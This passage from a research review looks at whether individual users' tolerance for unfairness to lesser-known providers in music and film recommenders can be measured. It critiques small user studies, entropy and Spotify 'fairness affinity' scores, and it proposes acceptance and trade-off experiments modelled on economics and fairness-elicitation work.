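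Ungruh and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Graus and Ferwerda in which people tended to like familiarity, but listeners who were highly engaged with music also associated it with less discovery, which could lower their satisfaction. This is some of the better evidence that reactions depend on the type of listener, but it concerns enjoyment, so it bears on receptivity rather than tolerance.

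The study of 40 listeners could not establish whether they differed in tolerance. It was too small to compare subgroups, and it happened to include 21 listeners with mixed tastes, 19 with niche tastes and none with mainstream tastes, the group most likely to dislike an obscure list. The published statistics also imply that the main test treated the 120 ratings as if they came from 120 different people. Such a test ignores how each listener's rating changed from one list to the next, which is the information needed to compare listeners' tolerance. Even those changes would be hard to interpret, because each person rated each kind of list only once, and some would probably have given a different rating on another day.

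### Why unchanged choices reveal little

In *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation* (2026), Khan, Herder and colleagues tested whether information about fairness would change what people prefer. Their 28 participants, who lived in the Netherlands and were aged 25 to 61, ranked 20 well-known songs by personal taste. Twelve of the songs represented female artists, older music, LGBTQ+ culture, or music in Dutch, French or German. The other eight were mainstream hits. Participants then sorted songs into these categories and compared their sorting with the researchers'. Finally, they saw their original ranking with category labels added and could change it. Twenty-four changed nothing, and the other four made small adjustments.

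Participants hardly agreed on how to rank the songs. Khan and colleagues compared every pair of participants with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two people put the songs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The average was 0.056, meaning that if one participant preferred one song to another, a second participant shared that preference about 53% of the time, barely more than by chance. Scores for individual pairs ranged from −0.600 to 0.505. They caution that a sample of 28 people is too small to detect such weak agreement reliably.

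Neither result is a finding about tolerance. Participants made these rankings before any labels appeared, so the low agreement reflects taste. Whether two listeners rank alike doesn't show whether they would accept the same shortfall for lesser-known artists.

The unchanged rankings are consistent with almost any level of tolerance. Participants were listing their own favourites, and someone who cares a great deal about female artists has no reason to exaggerate how much they like a song. The songs were also familiar ones, by artists such as Lady Gaga, so moving one up would hardly have helped a neglected musician. The researchers suggest that participants kept their first answers to be consistent. That is plausible, but nobody ranked the songs a second time without labels, so the experiment cannot show how much the labels mattered. Participants may also have learned little from the labels,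 since they had just spent two tasks thinking about the categories. One participant found it "useless to categorize music based on the author's attribute".

People's choices can conflict with their views about fairness. Dinnissen, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Fairness and Diversity in User Choices and Perceptions*, asked 18 people to think aloud during a playlist task and then interviewed them. Information about fairness helped participants reflect, but they chose by taste, sometimes against the values they had expressed. Estimating tolerance from the playlists alone would therefore overstate how much unfairness these people accept. The study shows that such conflicts occur, but with 18 participants and no numerical measure, it gives little idea of how they vary from person to person.

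Staying with a service is no better evidence of acceptance, since a platform could easily mistake resignation for tolerance. Many of Holm and Sørensen's respondents were dissatisfied with their platform but felt unable to leave because they would lose playlists, friend lists and shared listening. Many also felt powerless to influence the system.

### Listeners who set the level themselves

In *User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations*, Khan, Nieuwkoop and Masthoff (2025) let 42 people aged 19 to 25, all living in the Netherlands, state their preferences directly. Each participant picked ten favourite songs and then set four sliders, for the popularity of the music, the gender of the artists, their nationality, and the variety of genres. The sliders ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. An OpenAI GPT model then recommended ten songs to suit the participant's favourites and settings.

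The average settings were about 45 for popularity, 43 for artist gender, 49 for nationality and 22 for genre, where a low number meant staying close to familiar genres. The first three averages are near the starting point, but individual listeners' settings differed. Participants who said after listening that popularity, gender or nationality was important to them had moved that slider much further than those who did not.

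Views were most polarised on artist gender. A slight majority considered it important and made large adjustments, while the rest barely moved the slider. The average setting was still near 50, so the majority probably moved the slider in both directions and their adjustments largely cancelled out.

This is the most direct evidence that people want different things from a fairness control. It doesn't show that their tolerances differ, because a slider records the kind of list a person would like. Participants were given no stated standard, and they didn't know how much relevance they would lose at a given setting or how much exposure any artist would gain. The genre slider, which nearly everyone considered important, is mostly about a listener's own taste.

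The gender slider is particularly hard to interpret because opposite settings could express the same view of fairness. It ran from "the same gender" to "diverse genders". If "the same" refers to the artists of the ten favourite songs, listeners who want the service to promote women would move the slider toward "the same gender" when their favourites are all by women, and toward "diverse genders" when their favourites are all by men.

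Participants rated the system's fairness at about 5 out of 7 and their sense of control at about 5.5, and the two ratings were strongly correlated (0.84). Perhaps people find a list fairer when they have had a say in it, whatever it contains. The study had no comparison group without sliders, so it cannot test this. Each person also took part only once, and some might choose different settings a week later.

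### Do women tolerate less unfairness?

Luo and colleagues offer little support for their suggestion that female users may prioritise fairness more than male users. Their survey mentions a study in which a criminal defendant's race mattered to women predicting reoffending. If women's predictions depended on race, that doesn't suggest greater concern for equal treatment. The survey also describes an experiment on image search in which people with sexist beliefs were less likely to notice and report gender bias. This links people's beliefs to whether they notice unfairness, but it doesn't show how much unfairness they tolerate, because people may stay silent about a bias either because they don't notice it or because they accept it.

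Smith and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Emma Pierson on gender differences in beliefs about algorithmic fairness, so it is plausible that tolerance for unfairness also differs by gender. But what people consider fair is different from how much unfairness they will accept, and none of the experiments on film and music recommendations tests whether tolerance differs between women and men. More than 95% of the participants in Alves and colleagues' experiment were women, too many for a useful comparison with men. The slider study had 17 women and 25 men, the ranking study 14 women and 13 men, and Ungruh and colleagues' study 17 women and 23 men. None of these three studies reports attitudes to fairness separately by gender, and their samples are too small to detect anything but a very large difference. Even with the slider study's 42 participants, a standard test would reliably detect only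 a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, roughly twice the largest effect in the film experiment.

Even a real gender difference in tolerance would be a poor basis for personal thresholds. If women's tolerance were lower on average by 0.3 of a standard deviation, a randomly chosen man would still be less tolerant than a randomly chosen woman about 42% of the time. A service that set thresholds by gender would misjudge many people and would also treat them differently because of their gender. Luo and colleagues object to such treatment elsewhere in the survey, arguing that constantly recommending sports news to men violates their right to varied news, even if men like sports news more on average.

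## Can a person's tolerance be inferred from past behaviour?

A platform with millions of users can't interview them all, and many would never use a slider. Designers have therefore tried to infer each person's attitude from existing records, such as ratings, loans and songs played. Some use entropy, which measures how widely a person's choices are spread. Researchers at Spotify used "fairness affinity", which compares a listener's satisfaction with two kinds of playlist. Both scores are meant to measure receptivity, although their inventors call it tolerance. Fairness affinity could measure receptivity fairly well with the right data, but neither measures how much unfairness to providers a person would accept.

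### How evenly a person spreads their choices

Liu and Burke assume that someone who has chosen items from many providers will be open to seeing more of them. For each user, they add up the ratings given to each provider's items and divide by the total of all the user's ratings. This gives every provider a share, and the user's score is the entropy of the shares:

τ = −Σ share × log(share)

Suppose 90% of a listener's ratings go to one record label and 10% to another. With natural logarithms, the first label contributes 0.095 and the second 0.230, so the score is 0.325. Equal shares give 0.693, the highest possible score with two labels, and a listener who rates music from only one label scores zero.

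Because the shares depend on the sum of the ratings, items a person disliked also count as interest. A viewer who gives five stars to five films from one studio and one star to five films from another has shares of 83% and 17%, and a score of 0.45. This is higher than the score of 0.325 for the listener above, even though the viewer clearly doesn't want more films from the second studio.

The formula also doesn't account for how many items each provider offers. On the lending site Kiva, Liu and Burke treated eight world regions as the providers and grouped similar loans into 6,410 categories, of which 30.4% were African and 2.0% were from Oceania. A lender who made many loans at random from this catalogue would score about 1.76. The maximum, 2.08, requires equal shares for all eight regions, so a lender can reach it only by seeking out regions with few loans. Doing so may show concern for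 neglected borrowers, but it is still a preference for certain regions.

Kiva was also their only real test of the idea, because their two sets of film ratings contained no information about providers. They invented ten providers and assigned the films to them at random, so viewers could not have had preferences among them. Differences between viewers' scores must have come from chance, the number of films each viewer had rated, and the ratings they gave.

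### A separate score for each feature

A person can be open to variety in one feature of an item but not in another. Sonboli, Eskandanian and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Multi-aspect Fairness through Personalized Re-ranking*, therefore calculate a separate entropy for each feature, such as a loan's region or economic sector. They base it on the fraction of items in the user's history that have each value of the feature, without weighting by ratings.

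They give the example of a lender who has made three loans, all to women in Africa and all for under $500, but in three different sectors: agriculture, health and clothing. The lender's entropy is zero for region, gender and amount, and 1.10 for sector. If loans for education and for conflict zones are underfunded, the system can recommend such loans when the borrowers are African women, with some hope that the lender will fund them. A loan to a man in Asia who raises livestock might also help a neglected borrower, but it departs from the lender's habits in every respect. A single score based on region would have classed this lender as unwilling to accept any change.

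Sonboli and colleagues calculated the scores for 4,005 Kiva lenders and a sample of 6,000 film viewers. Some lenders spread their loans over many sectors and others over few, and some lent to only one country. Most viewers watched films of many genres, though some kept to the same few, and viewers' choices generally varied less by country of production than by genre. The paper shows this variation in charts but gives no averages or ranges.

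The scores can be compared between people, but Sonboli and colleagues warn that differences across features are "not meaningful", because they depend on how common each value is. If nearly all the films on offer came from one country, even a viewer who chose at random would have low entropy for country. The researchers suggest measuring how far each person's history differs from what is normal for the feature, but leave this to future work.

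### Spotify's fairness affinity

Entropy describes what people chose, so the designer still has to guess how they would respond to something else. Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018) studied that response directly in music streaming. *Towards a Fair Marketplace* proposes a recommender that takes account of what they call a consumer's "tolerance towards fair content".

The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes their method in detail. They sorted artists into equal-sized groups by popularity, counted a playlist's artists in each group, and added the square roots of those counts to get its fairness score. With two groups, a playlist of ten popular artists scores 3.16 (the square root of ten), one with eight popular and two lesser-known artists scores 4.24, and one with five of each scores 4.47. Because of the square root, the first artist from a neglected group adds more to the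 score than the next.

A user's fairness affinity is their satisfaction with fair playlists minus their satisfaction with relevant ones, which are those that best match their taste. A listener who is satisfied with 60% of the relevant playlists and 55% of the fair ones has an affinity of −0.05. A positive affinity means the listener prefers the fair playlists.

The data covered 400,000 Spotify users, 49,000 artists and 5,000 playlists. The log contains responses only to the playlists that the service showed, so the researchers used inverse propensity scoring to estimate how satisfied people would have been under a different rule. This method keeps the cases where the new rule would have picked the same playlist and divides each response by the probability that the service would show that playlist. If a playlist had a one-in-ten chance of appearing, the listener's response to it counts ten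 times, which makes up for the occasions when it could have appeared and didn't. The estimate is right on average, provided that the service chose playlists partly at random, recorded the probabilities and gave every relevant option some chance.

The survey reports that choosing playlists for fairness alone cut average satisfaction by 35% compared with choosing for relevance alone, so the typical listener's affinity was probably well below zero. It doesn't report how much individuals differed, which matters most for a personal threshold. Mehrotra and Carterette's slides on Spotify's research, *KDD 2020 Marketplace Tutorial Rishabh Part 4* (2020), state that users are receptive to different extents and contrast inactive users with heavy ones, but they don't give the size of the difference either.

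### Do people with varied habits welcome unfamiliar items?

The entropy scores are useful only if past behaviour predicts tolerance. Mehrotra and Carterette's slides describe a direct test, in which researchers used randomised data to measure how receptive Spotify listeners were to "divergent" recommendations. The diversity of a person's listening did not predict one of the measures, which was based on engagement, but a model using other features of the users predicted it with 70% accuracy. That accuracy is hard to judge because the slides don't give the proportion of listeners who were receptive. It would be decent if half were, but if 70% were, labelling every listener receptive would do as well.

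This is the strongest evidence against inferring receptivity from variety, but it does not quite test Liu and Burke's formula. The slides illustrate diversity with the generalist-specialist score, which Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) describe in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. Spotify represents songs as points in a space where songs that often share a playlist are close together. The score is the average similarity between the songs a person plays and the centre of that person's listening, so a high score indicates a specialist. Anderson and colleagues prefer it to entropy because entropy ignores how alike the items are. Someone who divides their time between two Beatles songs has the same entropy as someone who divides it between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

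Anderson and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment, and its result seems to support the opposite conclusion. Recommending songs by relevance worked for everybody, but it mattered much more to specialists than to generalists. This suggests that people with varied habits do tolerate less relevant songs better.

Both findings may be right, since they concern different responses to different recommendations. As with gender, a real difference between group averages may be little help in predicting how one person will respond. If generalists were on average more receptive than specialists by a tenth of a standard deviation, a randomly chosen generalist would be more receptive than a randomly chosen specialist only about 53% of the time.

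"Divergent" can also mean several things. *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021), a thesis, separates songs that depart from a listener's habits from songs that are less popular. A jazz fan may gladly play an obscure jazz trio and skip a chart-topping country singer. The jazz fan's openness to obscure artists matters for provider fairness, but a score based on genre variety would not measure it.

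### When the recommender has narrowed the history

A person's history reflects what the system offered as well as what the person wanted. Suppose a listener has no preference between a large label and a small one, and plays one in ten of the songs shown from each. If the service shows 900 songs from the large label and 100 from the small one, the listener's history will contain 90 songs from the large label and 10 from the small one.

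| | Large label | Small label |
|---|---|---|
| Songs shown | 900 | 100 |
| Songs played | 90 | 10 |
| Share of plays | 90% | 10% |
| Plays per song shown | 10% | 10% |

If shares of plays are used in place of ratings, this listener's entropy is 0.325, the same as that of someone who had equal access to both labels and chose the large one nine times out of ten. This listener's score is low entirely because of the recommender. If a re-ranker then uses the score to decide how strongly to promote small labels, it will recommend few of them to this listener, and the next score will be low too.

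There is good evidence that recommendations can narrow what people consume. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on about 900,000 Spotify users in 17 countries, in which personalised recommendations made individual users' podcast listening less diverse. Anderson and colleagues, using data on more than 100 million subscribers, found that the songs people sought out were usually much more varied than the ones an algorithm picked. They also found that subscribers whose listening became more varied over time tended to move away from algorithmic recommendations. Both of Anderson and colleagues' results are correlations, and some people may turn to an algorithm when they want more of the same.

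The effect varies between users, so a platform can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to everyone's score. In *Follow the guides*, Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) examined a year of listening by about 9,000 users of a streaming service. Recommendations from algorithms and from human editors could have opposite effects on the variety of a person's listening, and these effects depended strongly on the type of user.

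Randomised exposure would solve most of the problem. If the service fills a few places in each list at random, with known probabilities, it can compare how often a person plays songs from each label when offered them. In the table, those rates are equal, so the entropy rises to 0.693 when it is calculated from rates instead of plays. The drawback is that people will be offered some poorly chosen songs. A weaker remedy that avoids this is to use only music that people searched for or saved themselves, though they may have discovered some of it through earlier recommendations.

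Fairness affinity already depends on randomised data, so it largely avoids this error. But listeners whose playlists are randomised this month have still spent years hearing the same famous artists. If they like songs partly because they know them, their affinity will partly reflect what the service played them in the past.

### Too few records

Entropy is unreliable for users with short histories and tends to underestimate how varied their tastes are. A listener who is equally likely to choose either of two labels should score 0.693, but after two plays the score will be zero half the time, when both songs come from the same label. The average score is 0.35 after two plays, 0.48 after three and 0.64 after ten. A new user will therefore tend to look less receptive than an equally open user with a longer history.

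The three choices made by Sonboli and colleagues' lender establish little about the lender's tolerance. If half of the available loans were to women, a lender who ignored gender would still choose three loans to women one time in eight. The sector score is the highest possible from three loans, and a fourth loan in agriculture would lower it.

Two studies left out most of the less active users. Liu and Burke kept only Kiva lenders who had funded at least ten loan categories, which left 9,999 of 178,788, or under 6%. Sonboli and colleagues applied a similar filter and kept about 2%. Both studies needed denser data for the recommender to work, and Liu and Burke list new users among the problems still to solve. But if inactive and heavy users differ in receptivity, as Mehrotra and Carterette report, scores from the most active lenders are a poor guide to everyone else's tolerance.

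Estimating fairness affinity takes even more data per person because it is a difference between two averages. Suppose a listener is satisfied with about half of all playlists and has tried ten fair ones and ten relevant ones. The estimated affinity would have a standard error of about 0.22, far too large to distinguish mild enthusiasm from mild dislike. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 200 playlists of each kind, and inverse propensity weights usually add noise. The method can therefore give a good estimate of the average across 400,000 people but a very imprecise one for any individual.

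To find out how much history is enough, a platform can take users with long records, calculate each user's score from their first ten choices, and check how well it predicts the score from their next hundred. Until a user has that much history, it is safer to start from the average user's score and move toward the personal score as evidence accumulates.

### Tastes that change

Even a long history may describe someone who has since changed. In the interviews reported in *Diversity in the Music Listening Experience* (2022), one listener had thought classical music boring until recommendations introduced other styles of it. Another had never liked electronic dance music but came to enjoy it in the same way. If the service had treated their early histories as a fixed measure of receptivity, it might never have made those recommendations.

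Exposure may also make people more open in general. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, sent 110 people in Southern Europe electronic music, a genre unfamiliar to them, every day for 12 weeks. Highly diverse recommendations increased participants' willingness to explore the genre. The study was small and covered a single genre, so the effect may not generalise. If it does, the platform creates some of a user's receptivity, and a low score could be a reason to introduce new artists gradually instead of ceasing to recommend them.

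Tastes also vary from moment to moment. Most of the interviewees said they welcomed diversity on particular occasions. Entropy can hide this variation because it depends on the period chosen. Someone who plays only jazz in spring and only folk in autumn has a genre entropy of zero in each season but 0.693 across both, although they never wanted a mixed list.

Researchers would need to measure the same people repeatedly, ideally with some random recommendations in every period, to separate lasting differences from passing ones. If the same listeners scored as the most receptive each time, the score would be stable enough to use. Neither Liu and Burke nor Sonboli and colleagues compare a person's scores across periods. Mehrotra and Carterette report that receptivity predicts future engagement, which is different from predicting future receptivity.

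### Liking variety and accepting injustice

Better data of these kinds would improve the measurement of receptivity, but receptivity would still not be a measure of how much unfairness a person accepts. Sonboli and colleagues distinguish "list diversity", which serves the user, from "fairness-promoting diversity", which serves under-represented providers. Their entropy score depends on how varied the user's own choices are, not on which providers benefit. A listener who divides their time equally between two superstars scores 0.693, the same as one who divides it equally between a superstar and an unknown artist.

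People can also make the same choices for different reasons. One Kiva lender may spread loans across eight regions out of curiosity, and another because they think every region deserves a share. The second lender might object strongly if the site neglected Oceania, while the first might not care. A third lender may fund only one country because they believe the site neglects it. A designer would take this lender's zero entropy for country as low tolerance of diversity, even though the lender is acting out of concern for fairness.

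Fairness affinity has the same limitation. A listener who skips a playlist of lesser-known artists may have disliked it or been interrupted, so the skip doesn't show that they think the artists deserve less exposure. Robinson and Brown, who study how listeners respond to diverse music recommendations, note that much research relies on listening histories as a proxy for satisfaction. Using those histories as a proxy for moral attitudes requires a much stronger assumption, and none of these studies checks the scores against what users think providers are owed.

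People's past choices can show how much unfairness they accept only if they knew the fairness standard, how far providers' exposure fell below it and what correcting the shortfall would require them to give up. Ordinary records contain no such choices, because a listener sees ten songs but not how the service divides exposure among artists. Randomising exposure or measuring behaviour repeatedly for years can't make up for people's lack of this information.

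## How could a person's tolerance be measured by asking or by experiment?

A researcher can tell listeners what the fairness standard is and how far a list falls short of it, which ordinary listening records do not include. The listeners' answers can then begin to show how much unfairness they accept. An acceptance test would vary the shortfall to find the point at which a person starts to reject the list. A trade-off test would make people choose between relevance and a larger share for small providers. Researchers do not appear to have run either proposed test in full on recommendations, though they have tried most of the parts on other problems, such as sharing money and predicting crime.

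### Accepting or rejecting a gap

Suppose a music service aims to give small artists half of the exposure in each list. The exposure gap, g, is the amount by which a list falls short of that aim, so a list with a gap of 0.4 gives small artists 10%. The acceptance test would have four steps:

1. The researcher explains the standard and checks that the participant can tell which of two lists has the larger gap.
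2. The participant sees a list with its gap stated, and accepts or rejects it.
3. The participant repeats this for gaps from 0 to 0.5, in random order and several times each. All the lists are about equally relevant to the participant, so that nobody rejects an unfair list just because it is dull.
4. The researcher fits a logistic curve to the answers:

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + exp(k(g − t)))

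Here t is the person's threshold (the gap they accept half the time), and k is how sharply their acceptance falls around that point. The table gives the chance of acceptance for three imaginary listeners.

| Gap | t = 0.3, k = 10 | t = 0.5, k = 10 | t = 0.3, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 73% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 50% | under 1% |

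At a gap of 0.4, the first listener accepts 27% of the time and the second 73%, so a single answer is weak evidence about which of them gave it. If k is 10, twenty answers at gaps close to the threshold would reduce the standard error of t to about 0.045. That is precise enough to distinguish a threshold of 0.3 from one of 0.5, but not from one of 0.35.

A person rejects a gap of size t half the time, so t isn't quite the largest gap they accept. For 90% acceptance, a service would have to limit the gap to about 0.08 for the first listener and 0.23 for the third, although both have a t of 0.3.

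The researcher also has to decide what happens after a rejection. If rejecting has no downside, people can turn down every gap and feel virtuous. If they get a fairer but less relevant list instead, their threshold will depend on how much less relevant it is. A personal threshold therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how much relevance the person would have lost by refusing.

### Choosing between relevance and fairness

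The trade-off test measures this directly. It is a form of choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people repeatedly pick one option from a set and the researcher works out how much each feature influenced their choices. *Exploring Users' Perception of Collaborative Explanation Styles* (2018) used the method to study how people respond to an item's average rating and number of ratings, and notes that picking from a set resembles how users encounter recommendation lists.

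For fairness, the two features would be a list's relevance and its small-provider share. A simple model gives each list a value:

value = a × relevance + b × small-provider share

The chance that a listener chooses list B over list A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of B − value of A))). If a listener's weights are a = 4 for relevance and b = 1 for small-provider share, a 10-point rise in share offsets a 0.025 drop in relevance. For a second listener whose weights are both 4, the same rise offsets a 0.10 drop. Suppose list A has a relevance of 0.90 and a share of 10%, while list B has a relevance of 0.85 and a share of 30%. The first listener is indifferent and picks B half the time, while the second picks it about 65% of the time.

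The exchange rate depends only on the ratio of the weights. A listener with weights of 40 and 40 has the same exchange rate as one with 4 and 4, but would pick B more than 99% of the time. The size of the weights reflects how consistently a person chooses, so a researcher who compared people's raw fairness weights could mistake consistency for a stronger preference for fairness.

A listener with the same exchange rate can tolerate different shortfalls, depending on how well the lesser-known songs suit them. In the earlier list of ten songs, moving the ninth song to third place gave lesser-known artists 4.4 more points of exposure and lowered nDCG by about 0.03. Moving it to second place added another 2.9 points and lowered nDCG by slightly more than 0.03 again. If we take nDCG as relevance and exposure as share, the listener with weights of 4 and 1 would keep the original order and its seven-point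 shortfall. The listener with equal weights would want the song in third place, leaving a shortfall of 2.6 points. Both might have wanted no shortfall if the lesser-known songs had suited them better.

The fairness weight can also reflect a taste for unfamiliar music. To separate that taste from concern for fairness, some choices could keep the participant's own list the same and change only how much exposure small artists get in other people's lists. A listener who just enjoys obscure songs has no reason to care which option is chosen.

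An experiment in *Towards Principled User-side Recommender Systems* (2022) may be the closest anyone has come to running this kind of test on recommendations. Crowd workers saw two film lists side by side, one from an ordinary recommender and one from a recommender with a fairer mix of release dates. They judged the fairer lists about as relevant as the ordinary ones, or slightly less so. But they were comparing the quality of the lists, not saying what they would give up for fairness, and the pooled results cannot show how individual workers differed.

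### Fifty decisions about sharing money

Economists have measured how individuals trade off their own gain against someone else's, with much more data per person. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, had 76 Berkeley students each make 50 decisions about dividing tokens with an anonymous student. The exchange rate changed every time, so giving up one token could bring the other student much more or much less than one. The computer then picked one decision per student at random and paid it out in real money.

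They first checked whether each student's choices were consistent. A student contradicted themselves if they chose one division when a second was affordable, and later chose the second when the first was cheaper. A consistency index, which is 1 when there are no contradictions, was above 0.90 for 54 of the 76 students. Simulated students who chose at random averaged 0.60, and only 12 in 25,000 passed 0.90. Most of the real students were therefore following some preference, which a researcher could estimate.

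Twenty students kept everything. After also setting aside the least consistent, the researchers fitted this formula to each of the remaining 45:

value = [α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on one's own payoff, and ρ describes how the person responds as giving becomes more expensive. A person with ρ near 1 cares about the total payoff and gives only when giving is cheap, while a person with a very negative ρ tries to keep the two payoffs equal at any price. By this measure, 22 of the 45 leaned toward a larger total and 14 toward equality. Most of the others spent about the same proportion on giving whatever the price.

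A recommender experiment could copy the design by changing how much relevance a listener must give up for each point of exposure. Fisman and colleagues' 2007 version adds choices involving three people, which separate a person's willingness to give from their views on how two others should share. A recommender experiment needs the same separation, because someone may refuse to hear duller songs for the sake of small artists and still object to a service that favours stars over those artists. The acceptance test, which holds relevance constant, comes closer to measuring that objection, while the trade-off test measures willingness to give up relevance.

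### Asking people to judge what is fair

Computer scientists have mostly asked people about fairness to learn which standard they hold. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of criminal defendants each and asked whether the two in each pair should get the same prediction of reoffending. For each student, an algorithm then looked for the most accurate predictor that respected those judgments to within a gap of γ. If γ were 0.1 and a student wanted two defendants treated alike, a predictor that gave one a 0.8 chance of a good outcome and the other 0.5 would exceed the limit, because the gap is 0.3.

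Some students' judgments allowed a large reduction in unfairness for a slight loss of accuracy, while for others the loss was nearly as large as possible. The number of pairs a student marked explained only part of this variation. Among students who marked about 16 pairs, error rates at γ = 0.3 still varied by nearly eight percentage points. Although these differences between people are large, the researchers set γ, the part that corresponds to a tolerance, and never asked the students how large a gap they would accept.

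In theory, a researcher can also recover the balance a person strikes between fairness and accuracy. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, assume that a person judges a classifier (a system that sorts cases into categories) by this cost:

cost = (1 − λ) × cost of errors + λ × cost of gaps between groups

In their method, the person only chooses which of two classifiers they prefer. The first comparisons use classifiers that treat all groups identically, so only errors can affect the choice. The next introduce gaps between groups to find which gaps the person minds most, and the last narrow down λ by repeated halving. The order is clever because each stage isolates one unknown. A version for listeners would start with lists that have equal exposure gaps and differ only in relevance.

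Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on simulated people and recovered their weights closely. The number of questions would be a problem with real people. Even two groups and two possible outcomes take several hundred comparisons, by the paper's formula, at the precision used in the tests. The theory also assumes that people answer wrongly only when two options are nearly equal, but a tired participant can get an easy question wrong.

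Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tested a simpler version, without a fairness term, on ten people who compared the errors of cancer tests. The fitted weights counted a correctly detected cancer roughly 2 to 31 times as much as a correct all-clear, though the search was too coarse to make the higher figure precise. The weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's next 15 choices. When the researchers asked directly how much worse one kind of error was than the other, nobody could answer with full confidence, which is a good reason to prefer comparisons.

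People can state a fairness threshold if someone explains the standard first. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) had 18 people without AI expertise use an interactive tool to explore several definitions of fairness in credit rating. Each then set the largest difference between groups that they would still call fair. The answers ranged from 0% to 30%, with a mean of 9.3% and a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

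This comes closest to a direct measurement of personal tolerance, though it concerns credit rather than recommendations. Each person gave the figure only once, and the answers were probably rough, since 15 of the 18 were multiples of five and more than half were exactly 5% or 10%. Participants also preferred different definitions of fairness, so two people who both answered 10% may have had different gaps in mind.

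### Real differences or noise?

One answer per person is not enough to distinguish real differences between people from chance, and the film experiment has this limitation because each viewer chose only once. If half of 100 listeners accept a gap of 0.4, all 100 may have a threshold of 0.4, or 50 may have a threshold of 0.3 and the other 50 a threshold of 0.5 (with k = 10 throughout).

Showing everyone the same gap ten times would separate the two cases. About 11% of the identical listeners would accept it fewer than three times or more than seven, compared with about 47% of the mixed group.

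Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected similar data on a harder moral question in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In the larger of their two studies, 82 people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some choices appeared twice in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, with the patients' positions swapped and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. In one case, the answers split 53% to 47% between the two patients. If everyone had been choosing more or less at random, each person's more frequent answer would have made up about 60% of their total, but it made up 86%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from lasting differences of opinion between people.

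Individuals still departed from their usual answer in such contested cases 10–18% of the time across the two studies, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Borderline exposure gaps are the difficult cases in an acceptance test, so we should expect a good deal of noise in people's answers about them, and those answers are the most informative about where a person's threshold lies.

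A statistical model can estimate both how much people's thresholds really differ and how noisy their answers are. It assumes that thresholds are spread around a population average and that each answer reflects the person's threshold plus some noise. If repeated answers vary as much within people as between them, the estimated spread of thresholds shrinks toward zero. For choices between lists, the usual version is a mixed logit model, which gives each person their own weights.

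The model also moves uncertain personal estimates toward the average. Suppose thresholds average 0.3 with a true standard deviation of 0.1, and one listener's answers alone give an estimate of 0.5. After five answers the best estimate is about 0.41, and after twenty it is about 0.47. The model should also let the steepness k vary between people. Otherwise, someone who answers at random will seem to have an ordinary threshold near the middle of the tested range.

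Repeated measurements of each person's credit-rating threshold would help separate lasting differences between people from variation in each person's own answers. If the same person's answers typically varied by five points from one occasion to another, the true standard deviation between people would be about 5.6 points instead of the observed 7.5. If they varied by 7.5 points, there might be no lasting differences.

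*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) treats people's fairness judgments as subjective and noisy, and suggests combining many users' answers to reduce the problem. That works for finding a shared standard, but it would hide the differences between people that a study of personal thresholds needs to measure. Such a study has to average each person's answers separately.

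Repeating the questions within one sitting isn't enough, because people remember their answers and their mood stays much the same. The researcher also needs to retest them some weeks later. Even the two-week gap in the kidney studies is short for a service that plans to store a threshold and use it for a year.

### Hypothetical answers and costly choices

Many people say they would accept a lot of unfairness in return for accuracy. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans about imaginary systems for insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants asked to choose between accuracy and fairness had four options, ranging from a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate. Depending on the scenario, 68% to 80% of them chose one of the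 two more accurate options. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, also found that support for algorithms with more equal effects dropped sharply as those algorithms fell further behind in accuracy.

The wording may have greatly affected the answers in the study by Bosri and colleagues. Favouring brunettes is an unusual bias with no history of oppression behind it, and people might have been stricter about race. The words "strongly" and "moderately" don't specify an amount. After a pilot, the researchers removed the option of having no preference, so people with no view had to express one. Many participants considered inaccuracy itself unfair, so some who chose accuracy may have thought they were choosing fairness.

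A recommender study would face similar problems, because the same list can be described as "small artists get 13% of the exposure", "small artists fall seven points short" or "small artists lose a third of their fair share". The researcher could assign these wordings at random and measure how much the thresholds change. In the 500-person film study, a short message raised fairness ratings even though the kind of list stayed the same.

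People may also answer as the person they would like to be. Dokoupil (2023) found that users who said they were willing to try novel and diverse items did not always accept them, and Dinnissen and colleagues saw a similar conflict between listeners' fairness values and their playlists. Anonymity should help, which is why Fisman and colleagues put students in separate cubicles and paid them privately.

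Giving choices real consequences should also help. A researcher could tell listeners that one of their choices, picked at random, will become their playlist for the next week, and that the artists on it will receive real plays. Listeners who favored small artists would then have to give up some songs they prefer. An hour of dull songs would probably be too small a sacrifice to reveal much.

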